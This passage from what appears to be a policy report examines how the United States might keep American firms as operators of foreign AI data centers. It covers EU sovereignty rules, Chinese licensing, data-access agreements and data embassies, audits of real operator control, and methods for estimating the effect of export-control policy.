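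| 4 | Control over all the software as well | About 1% | Clouds built on European or open-source software |

An American company may already find level 2 difficult, because it would have to show that its parent cannot make the European service obey foreign sanctions that European law does not accept. U.S. law requires the parent to obey those sanctions, so an auditor would have to believe that the European staff could ignore the parent's orders. At level 3, even technical support has to come from companies free of foreign control, so Google could license software to S3NS but could not send its own engineers to repair it. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) explains that level 4 bars foreign companies from controlling how the software develops, which would probably exclude S3NS.

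The United States could apply to become an approved country for level 3. It would qualify only if it had no legal power to force a cloud company to disrupt its service or follow American sanctions, respected EU limits on access to data, and kept its own market open to European providers. Washington would have to give up its strongest powers over American operators to keep them eligible for about 9% of public-sector work. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, has conceded that American companies will find the top levels very difficult to reach while the CLOUD Act remains in force.

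The criteria, however, do not cover hardware at any level. A level 4 cloud could run entirely on Nvidia chips, so American export controls would still apply to it after all American operators had left.

The act is still a proposal. EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a European Parliament briefing of November 18, reports that several European organizations support it and that others, mostly non-European, complain of discrimination. According to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026), members of the Parliament said that month that the act should give Europe more control over essential technology and help its own industry grow. Mondaq doesn't expect the act to be adopted before 2027, and most of the rules would apply a year after it entered into force.

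Critics disagree about how much the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would change. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, objects to the act in Peters's *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026). ICLE expects public bodies to choose higher levels than they need, and private customers may copy them. Open Future predicts in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that the act will mostly preserve the status quo, partly because few activities would meet the legal test for the higher levels.

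Open Future's prediction seems more plausible for the first few years. About 90% of public-sector work would stay at levels American companies can at least try to reach, and the preference for European products would count for at most 15 of 120 points in a tender. The act may matter more as a model, since it gives other governments a ready-made list of conditions for excluding American operators from sensitive work.

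### China

China already excludes foreign companies from the operating role in most cases. Its telecommunications rules have generally kept them from holding the license that a cloud service needs, so AWS and Microsoft supply technology to Chinese operators. Sinnet runs AWS's Beijing region, NWCD runs the one in Ningxia, and 21Vianet runs Azure. Customers sign contracts with these operators and need accounts separate from the ones they use elsewhere. In 2017 AWS sold its equipment in Beijing to Sinnet for up to 2 billion yuan, about $300 million, to comply with Chinese law.

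American companies accepted these terms because China is a huge market. Malaysia could not be sure of getting the same deal, since a cloud company that disliked its terms could serve many Malaysian customers from Singapore. India or the EU would have a better chance. If American companies agree to local operators in one large market, they will find it harder to tell the next government that this cannot work.

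### Data-access agreements

The CLOUD Act lets the U.S. government sign agreements under which each country's investigators can order data directly from companies in the other. The United States has had one with Britain since October 2022 and one with Australia since January 2024. Talks with the EU and Canada have gone on for years.

The host removes legal obstacles that could stop companies under its jurisdiction from answering American orders. In return, its police no longer have to wait months for the Justice Department to process each request to an American company. Britain has used this heavily, sending American companies more than 20,000 requests in the first two years, while the United States sent only 63 in the other direction, according to the U.S. Justice Department.

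These agreements cover only serious crimes. They reduce the value of an American operator, because U.S. investigators can send an order to a British provider too. That is a reason to sign them with countries where American companies may lose the operating role anyway.

In 2025, members of Congress questioned whether the agreement with Britain should continue, because the British government had secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted backups. An agreement with the EU could also fail in court, since European judges have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. If it survived, it would meet part of the Commission's condition on access to data, but it would not affect the conditions on sanctions and disruption.

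### Trade commitments

A host could promise in a trade agreement not to require local operators. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement already forbids most rules that make a company keep its computers in a particular country. It does not directly stop a government from deciding who may run them, so Washington would need to ask for a new clause. In an October 2025 trade deal, Malaysia promised not to make American cloud companies pay part of their revenue into a domestic fund, which shows that hosts will sometimes accept terms written for this industry.

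The host would give up a way to help its own companies in return for lower tariffs or better access to the American market. But trade agreements usually contain exceptions for national security and government purchases, and many also have one for public order. The Commission says its act would help protect public order, wording that would be useful in defending the act against a U.S. challenge.

Enforcement is also slow. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has not functioned since 2019, and a bilateral case could take longer than the working life of a set of AI chips. By the time the United States won, the local operator might have been running the site for years. A host that makes a promise under the threat of tariffs is also likely to keep it only as long as it believes the threat.

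### Data embassies and special zones

A data embassy is a facility, or part of one, where a host government lets foreign law govern the data. Estonia pioneered the idea by placing backups of its government's data in Luxembourg. The host gives up some authority over what happens inside and hopes to attract investment, as well as customers who would not otherwise trust its courts.

Bahrain has had such a law since 2018, but it generally applies the law of the *customer's* country. If a Kuwaiti bank stored its data with AWS in Bahrain, Kuwaiti law would govern the data even though the operator is American. Bahrain's law could therefore reassure foreign customers without giving the U.S. government anything.

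Saudi Arabia put out a broader draft for consultation in 2025. Some foreign operators would answer only to their home country's laws, and the Saudi state could not interfere with their computer systems, according to Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*. This would be close to ideal for an American operator, because a Saudi court could not order it to restore an account that the U.S. government had told it to close, even though the data would be in Riyadh.

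Saudi Arabia's promise of immunity is hard to trust because its ruler can change the law so quickly. Stephen Beard, who arranges data center deals at the property company Knight Frank, asked, "Who decides the law in Saudi Arabia?" Amrik Sangha, a consultant, pointed out that the plan also needed to deal with the private cables that would carry foreign data in and out. An agreement between the two governments, with arbitration abroad and compensation if Saudi Arabia ended the immunity early, would be safer than a Saudi law alone.

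Other governments can also use data embassy agreements, and France and Italy have made them with the UAE. If a French agency rented space in the UAE from an American company, French law might govern the data and block an American order. U.S. negotiators should therefore ask for protection that covers the operator as well as the customer, and settle whether the law of the operator's country or the customer's prevails when they conflict.

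Special economic zones usually offer faster permits or lower taxes, which make a site cheaper but do not determine who runs it. The Commission's act would create "acceleration zones" with permits within 12 months, whatever the operator's nationality. China has gone further since 2024 by allowing fully foreign-owned data center businesses in pilot areas of Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen. A pilot like that can open the operating role to American companies, but the government can just as easily withdraw that access.

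### How using an operator can cost Washington the role

Under all these deals, the more openly Washington uses American operators as an instrument of policy, the more reason hosts have to replace them. Cutting off one country also frightens governments elsewhere that may never have been at risk.

A simple model helps to show the cost. If an operator provides one unit of useful access a year, officials discount the future by 6% a year, and the yearly chance of losing the role is q, the role is worth about

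1 / (0.06 + q)

An operating role with a 5% yearly chance of loss is worth about 9.1 years of access. If Washington orders a cut-off in one country and the chance of loss there rises to 10%, the role's value falls by 2.8 years, to about 6.3. If ten similar hosts also become slightly more cautious, and the chance of loss in each rises from 5% to 6%, each of those roles loses about 0.8 years. Their combined loss is about 7.6 years, more than twice the loss in the country where the cut-off was ordered.

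The numbers are invented, but the result suggests a rule for officials. Giving up ten years of ordinary access may well be worthwhile to stop a weapons program, but almost certainly not to punish a single official or win a trade dispute.

Host governments do not always react quickly. European governments have complained about American surveillance for more than a decade, but European providers' market share has barely changed since 2022. Moving a ministry's software takes years, and the alternatives are often worse or more expensive. American officials could conclude that they can use the power several times before customers leave.

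That would be a mistake for new contracts. A government that can't easily leave its present provider can still write its next tender for a local one, and AI computing is growing so fast that new sites will soon have more capacity than old ones. The Commission's act works this way, by changing what public bodies may buy.

American companies can also depend on host governments. Chavez warns that Gulf money could draw these companies toward Emirati and Saudi priorities. A company that needs Saudi investment may lobby against a U.S. order before it is issued, so the U.S. government could lose influence over an American operator even while the operator's contract remains in place.

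### Written limits, encryption and shared oversight

One way to reassure host governments is a written agreement that lets Washington use an operator only to enforce chip controls, investigate serious crimes and stop work on weapons. The agreement could also require 90 days' notice before any other interruption and rule out any interruption to hospitals, power grids and government offices. The United States would give up little by accepting these limits, because it would rarely want to interrupt a hospital's services.

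An administration's promise not to interrupt essential services would be weak, because sanctions law gives presidents wide discretion and a president can reverse a predecessor's policy, as has happened with the chip rules since 2025. European officials would look at what U.S. law permits rather than what one administration says it will do. Only Congress could settle the matter, by forbidding sanctions orders that interrupt essential services in countries with an agreement.

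Companies have also made commitments of their own. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud services, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. The backup copies offer more protection than the promise to go to court, because European partners could use them to keep the services running if Microsoft lost.

IFP recommends confidential computing for host governments that worry about sovereignty. The chip keeps data encrypted in memory while processing it, so the operator's staff cannot normally read it. The customer can check a signed report from the chip before sending any data. This addresses the fear of spying fairly well, though the customer still has to trust the American company that designed the chip.

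Washington would lose less than it might seem, because the operator could still close an account and would keep its billing records, the most useful information for enforcing the chip rules.

Shared oversight deals more directly with a host government's fear of being cut off. The operator could be required to get approval from both governments before suspending a public service, with a faster procedure for suspected weapons work. Members of a joint committee could all see the same usage records and investigate complaints. Europol's checks on American requests for SWIFT data are somewhat similar.

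A joint committee would be slower because both governments would have to approve each decision, and the host might protect a favored company. The U.S. government also has no obvious office to take part. Chavez found that no central body monitors how American companies' AI infrastructure abroad is used, and that the group coordinating the AI exports program handles diplomacy and finance. Without engineers who can read usage records, the committee's American members would depend on the operator they oversee to explain them.

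Shared oversight is the most convincing of the three replies, because a host can see for itself whether it works. It should be limited to cut-offs of public services, since giving a host a veto over ordinary customer checks would be dangerous where officials might want to help a Chinese tenant.

The right combination depends on what each host fears. In Europe, Washington could give up almost all power to cut off public services, since it can usually get evidence through police cooperation. In the Gulf, it should insist on customer checks and the right to refuse Chinese tenants, given the doubts about G42's break with China. Brazil would probably care most about keeping its services running. An American company could hold the customer accounts there while a Brazilian partner kept a tested copy of the software and the staff to run it. The partner would cost money every year and might eventually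 become a competitor, but Brazil would have less reason to demand a competitor from the start.

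## Checking that the role is real and that the policy preserved it

A Brazilian partner that keeps its own copy of the software and trains its own staff could be running the data center after a few years, while the American company's name stays on the contract. If the U.S. government had paid for an American operator, its officials would need to check whether the American company was still running the data center. They would also want to know whether the company would have stayed without the money.

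### Who has control

An American firm is a real operator if it can find out who the customers are, stop serving any of them without needing the local partner's consent, and expect to keep that power for some years. It needs all three. A firm with 500 engineers on site but no power to close an account is little use to a sanctions official, so officials should not use a points system that lets a large staff make up for the missing power.

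**Administrator access.** Every cloud has a few top-level accounts that can create, change or delete all the others. If both partners hold such accounts, either may be able to lock the other out. The simplest check is a drill in which the firm's U.S. headquarters suspends a test customer's account without help from anyone at the site. An auditor records how long this takes and whether local staff can restore the account.

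The keys that sign software updates matter more to the operator's role than the keys that encrypt customers' files. A partner that controls the signing keys can install its own version of the software. If it does, the American firm is closer to a supplier than an operator.

**Staff.** The American firm should employ the people with administrator access and be able to dismiss them. This alone is weak evidence that its role is real. The German managers of the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, for example, work for AWS but might still refuse an American order.

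**Refusing customers.** Some contracts may let the local partner approve or overrule the firm's refusal of a customer. An auditor should ask for a list of customers the firm has turned away, especially any that the partner introduced. An empty list might only mean that every applicant was acceptable, so the auditor should also read the contract.

**Ending the contract.** A partner that can dismiss the American firm on 30 days' notice can probably discourage it from refusing a customer the partner favors. An option to buy the firm out at a fixed price has a similar effect and can end a ten-year role after three years.

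The table lists signs that a firm is an operator in name only, and where officials could find them.

| Warning sign | Visible in public records? | What an audit should check |
|---|---|---|
| The local partner signs customers' contracts and bills them | Often, in the service's standard terms | Whether the American firm receives the customers' real names |
| The partner can overrule a refusal | Rarely | The contract and past refusals |
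| The partner controls the top-level accounts or the keys that sign updates | No | Access logs and the result of a drill |
| Almost all the staff work for the partner | Partly, in job advertisements and company accounts | Who can dismiss the administrators |
| The partner can end the contract quickly or buy the firm out | Sometimes, in stock exchange filings or public tenders | The full contract, including side agreements |
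| The American firm earns a fixed license fee, whatever customers spend | Sometimes, in annual reports | Payments between the partners |

Auditors can also compare the firm's bills with the machines' usage records. The 8,000 accelerators near Lisbon can provide about 17.3 million hours of computing in 90 days. Suppose the American firm billed customers for 12 million hours, but the machines were busy for 16 million. The missing 4 million hours equal about 1,850 accelerators running continuously for the 90 days. Maintenance and the firm's own work might explain some of those hours. If others remain unexplained, someone is probably serving customers through accounts that the American firm does not control.

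U.S. officials would have to make such an audit a condition of a loan, a payment or an export license, or agree on it with the host government. The firm should also have to report any change in the contract or in control of the top-level accounts, since a handover could go unnoticed for months between yearly audits.

### What U.S. rules ask for now

The main chip rules classify companies by headquarters and ownership, which are easier to check than control. Morrison Foerster notes that under the November 2026 rule, American companies' license exemption in the five listed countries depends on reports from whoever ships or transfers the chips. The company that reports may have no role in running the data center, and a shipment record alone doesn't show who later holds the customer accounts.

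BIS applies a similar test to the companies it wants to keep from getting the chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026, because companies were unsure which rules still applied after the agency dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. The guidance confirmed that a license requirement from November 2023 covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a license for the chips, even if it hires an American firm to run them.

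The November rule's duty to check who owns or controls customers is broad, but a related ownership rule is not in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) describes an Affiliates Rule that automatically restricts any company at least 50% owned by firms on the Entity List. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. Until then, an operator that only compares customers' names with the Entity List could accept a company owned by firms on that list.

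BIS has asked for much more detail elsewhere. Under a January 2026 policy, companies applying to export certain advanced chips to China or Macau must show that the recipient will check its customers' identities and prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). They must also list remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* adds that applicants must describe the site's physical security. If the recipient rents out computing, the applicant must verify that the recipient will not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's authorization.

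BIS could ask American companies that use the exemption in Malaysia or Brazil many of the same questions. It would also need to ask who controls the top-level accounts, who can refuse a customer and who can end the operating contract. Companies already know the answers, so this would add little paperwork. Officials would still have to audit some sites, because a company that had given up control would have a reason to hide it.

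### Whether the policy made the difference

Even if audits confirm that American firms control most new data centers in the five listed countries, the license exemption may not be the reason. Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the policy. For a single site, it is how much the policy changes the probability that the operator is American, which is ΔP in the formula for ranking locations. Nobody can observe what would have happened at that site without the policy, but researchers can estimate an average effect by comparing groups of countries.

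One common method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in countries that a policy covers with the change in similar countries that it does not cover. The figures below are invented, and "share" means the percentage of new data center capacity that American firms operate.

| Countries | Share before the rule | Share after the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five listed countries | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
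| Similar countries | 42% | 50% | 8 points |
| Estimated effect of the rule | | | 7 points |

If the five countries had followed the same trend as the others, American firms' share there would have risen by 8 points to 48%. It reached 55%, so the rule's estimated effect is the remaining 7 points. If the five countries added 2,000 megawatts after the rule, American firms operate 1,100 of them, of which 140 are due to the rule and 960 would have had American operators anyway. Attributing the whole 15-point rise to the rule would put its effect at 300 megawatts, more than twice the estimate.

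The comparison assumes that the two groups' shares would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can check this by comparing the shares in each of several years before November 2026. If the share in the five countries was already rising faster, some or all of the 7 points may simply continue an older trend. Choosing the comparison countries is also difficult. The Philippines, Mexico and Chile are possible choices. Saudi Arabia is a poor choice because American companies need licenses there too, and so is the UAE because its rules changed in July 2026.

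BIS chose the five countries for their high risk of diversion, which probably means that Chinese customers were more important there than in most other countries. The worldwide limit on computing for Chinese customers took effect on the same day as the license requirement. Local operators that depended on those customers would lose business even without the exemption for American companies. The American share would then rise more in Malaysia than in Chile, and anyone relying on the simple comparison would wrongly attribute the difference to the exemption.

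Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing sites with similar numbers of Chinese customers. They could also look at data centers without advanced chips in the five countries, since the exemption should not directly help their operators. If the American share of those data centers rose 4 points more than in the comparison countries, only 3 of the 7 points could be attributed to the exemption.

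With only five countries, a single contract can decide the result. If a Malaysian company had won one 140-megawatt contract that went to an American firm, the American share would have been 48% and the estimated effect zero. Researchers can test how unusual the result is by re-estimating the effect as if the rule had covered a different five countries. With ten comparison countries, there are 3,003 ways to choose five from the fifteen. If many of those choices produce an effect of 7 points or more, chance could easily explain the original result. Counting thousands of individual data centers would not make up for the small number of countries, because sites in the same country share its laws, prices and politics.

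Projects signed before the rule could also distort the comparison. Suppose companies had chosen the operators for 1,200 of the 2,000 megawatts that opened afterwards before the rule, and American firms operated 740 of those. American firms would operate 360 of the remaining 800 megawatts, or 45%. If excluding earlier projects from the comparison countries too left the American share there at 50%, the estimated effect would become minus 3 percentage points. Researchers should therefore date each project by when the owner chose its operator. They should also examine the last months before the rule separately, because companies that had heard about the draft in August may have hurried or postponed their decisions.

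American companies may also move work from one country to another. Suppose the exemption led them to take over 70 megawatts in Malaysia that local firms would have run, and to give up 70 megawatts in Chile to local firms there. If each group of countries added 2,000 megawatts, the American share would rise by 3.5 points in the listed countries and fall by 3.5 points in the others. This would produce the entire 7-point effect, although American firms would operate no more capacity than without the exemption.

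The American share can rise even if American firms build nothing extra. If the rule stopped local companies from building about 255 megawatts, the same 960 American megawatts would make up 55% of a smaller total. Some officials might welcome that because it would keep chips from risky buyers, but it would not extend Washington's legal reach to any more computing. An evaluation should therefore report megawatts as well as shares, and total the American megawatts across both groups of countries.

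### What evaluations of investment insurance measure

The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), part of the World Bank Group, insures private investors against political risks in developing countries, much as DFC does for projects that serve American policy. Its evaluators rate how well each project met its development objectives. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2023* reports that 72% of MIGA's guarantee projects in fiscal years 2017–22 were rated satisfactory or better, the same share as in 2016–21.

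In Sub-Saharan Africa, the share fell from 72% to 50% over a longer period, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group. Without the African projects, the overall share would have risen by nine percentage points. The evaluators had expected weaker results there because investing in the region is hard.

These percentages describe how projects turned out, not how many depended on MIGA. A profitable power station in a stable country could earn a high rating even if a bank would have financed it without insurance. A struggling project in a poorer country could earn a low rating even though insurance might have made the investment possible. If U.S. officials judged their policy by the success of American-run data centers, they would have a reason to support the safest ones, which often need the least help.

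MIGA's record on claims is ambiguous in the same way. In its first 35 years, the agency issued $70 billion in guarantees and paid only 11 claims. Governments may have hesitated to harm projects that the World Bank Group had insured, and MIGA settled many disputes before they became claims. But the low number could also mean that MIGA insured mostly safe projects.

The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group treated additionality as a separate question in an evaluation of MIGA's guarantees against governments failing to pay their debts. In another review, the group could not easily check many of the outcomes promised in MIGA's project documents because they lacked specific indicators. It warned that its classification of the outcomes might not be fully objective.

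Commerce can avoid that problem in its own AI exports program if it records, before offering help, who operates each site and when the contract ends. It should keep the same records for applicants it turns down. If several proposals seem equally good and the department cannot fund them all, it could choose among them by lottery. Researchers could then use the losing companies to estimate fairly well what the winners would have done without help, though they would need many such cases to measure a small effect.

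### Finding out why firms stay or leave

Even a reliable estimate of 7 points would not explain why American firms stayed. A company that left because its Brazilian partner demanded the customer accounts needs a different policy from one that left because it could earn more in Texas. A starting point for studying these reasons is the dataset from Richardson and colleagues, which has more than 1,000 quotations about data centers' purposes, setbacks and dealings with American and Chinese companies. They labeled the setbacks by type and counted them by country, but did not otherwise analyze the quotations.

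Two researchers could separately label the reasons given in each quotation, such as price, data protection, fear of being cut off or the wish to build a local industry, then compare their labels and settle any differences. The quotations mostly give the views of foreign governments and companies, which may prefer to talk publicly about sovereignty rather than money. They are therefore better evidence of what hosts say they want than of why an American company gave up a contract.

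The researchers would next update the records, which end in the third quarter of 2024. For each of the roughly 140 projects with an American operator, they would find out whether it opened, who runs it now and when any change occurred. They should separate handovers from projects that were never built. If 100 of the projects ran for two full years and American firms handed over ten of them in that time, the annual loss rate would be about 5%. A measured rate could replace the invented one in the estimate of what Washington loses by using its operators too often.

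Ten handovers would be too few to separate the effects of taxes, chip rules, host laws and local competition. The researchers could add newer projects and try to identify the operators of the largest sites that have none listed in the dataset. They should also collect tenders that American firms lost or chose not to enter, because a list of existing American operators reflects only the contracts they won.

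Interviews could then fill in the reasons that public records leave out. The researchers might choose 12 pairs of similar sites, where an American firm kept the role at one site and gave it up at the other. Speaking to one person each from the American firm, the local partner and the host government about every site would take 72 interviews. A small team could manage that, though companies may refuse to discuss recent contracts. Interviewing former employees and promising not to name the site could help.

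The interviewers should ask when the firm made its decision, what other use it had for the money and chips, and what would have changed its mind. Where possible, they should ask for board papers or emails from the time. An executive who hopes for a subsidy has a reason to say that $170 million would have changed the firm's decision, and a local partner may blame Washington for a dispute that was about fees. If these records show that the firm had already decided to leave before it discussed costs with anyone, a cheaper loan probably would not have kept it there.
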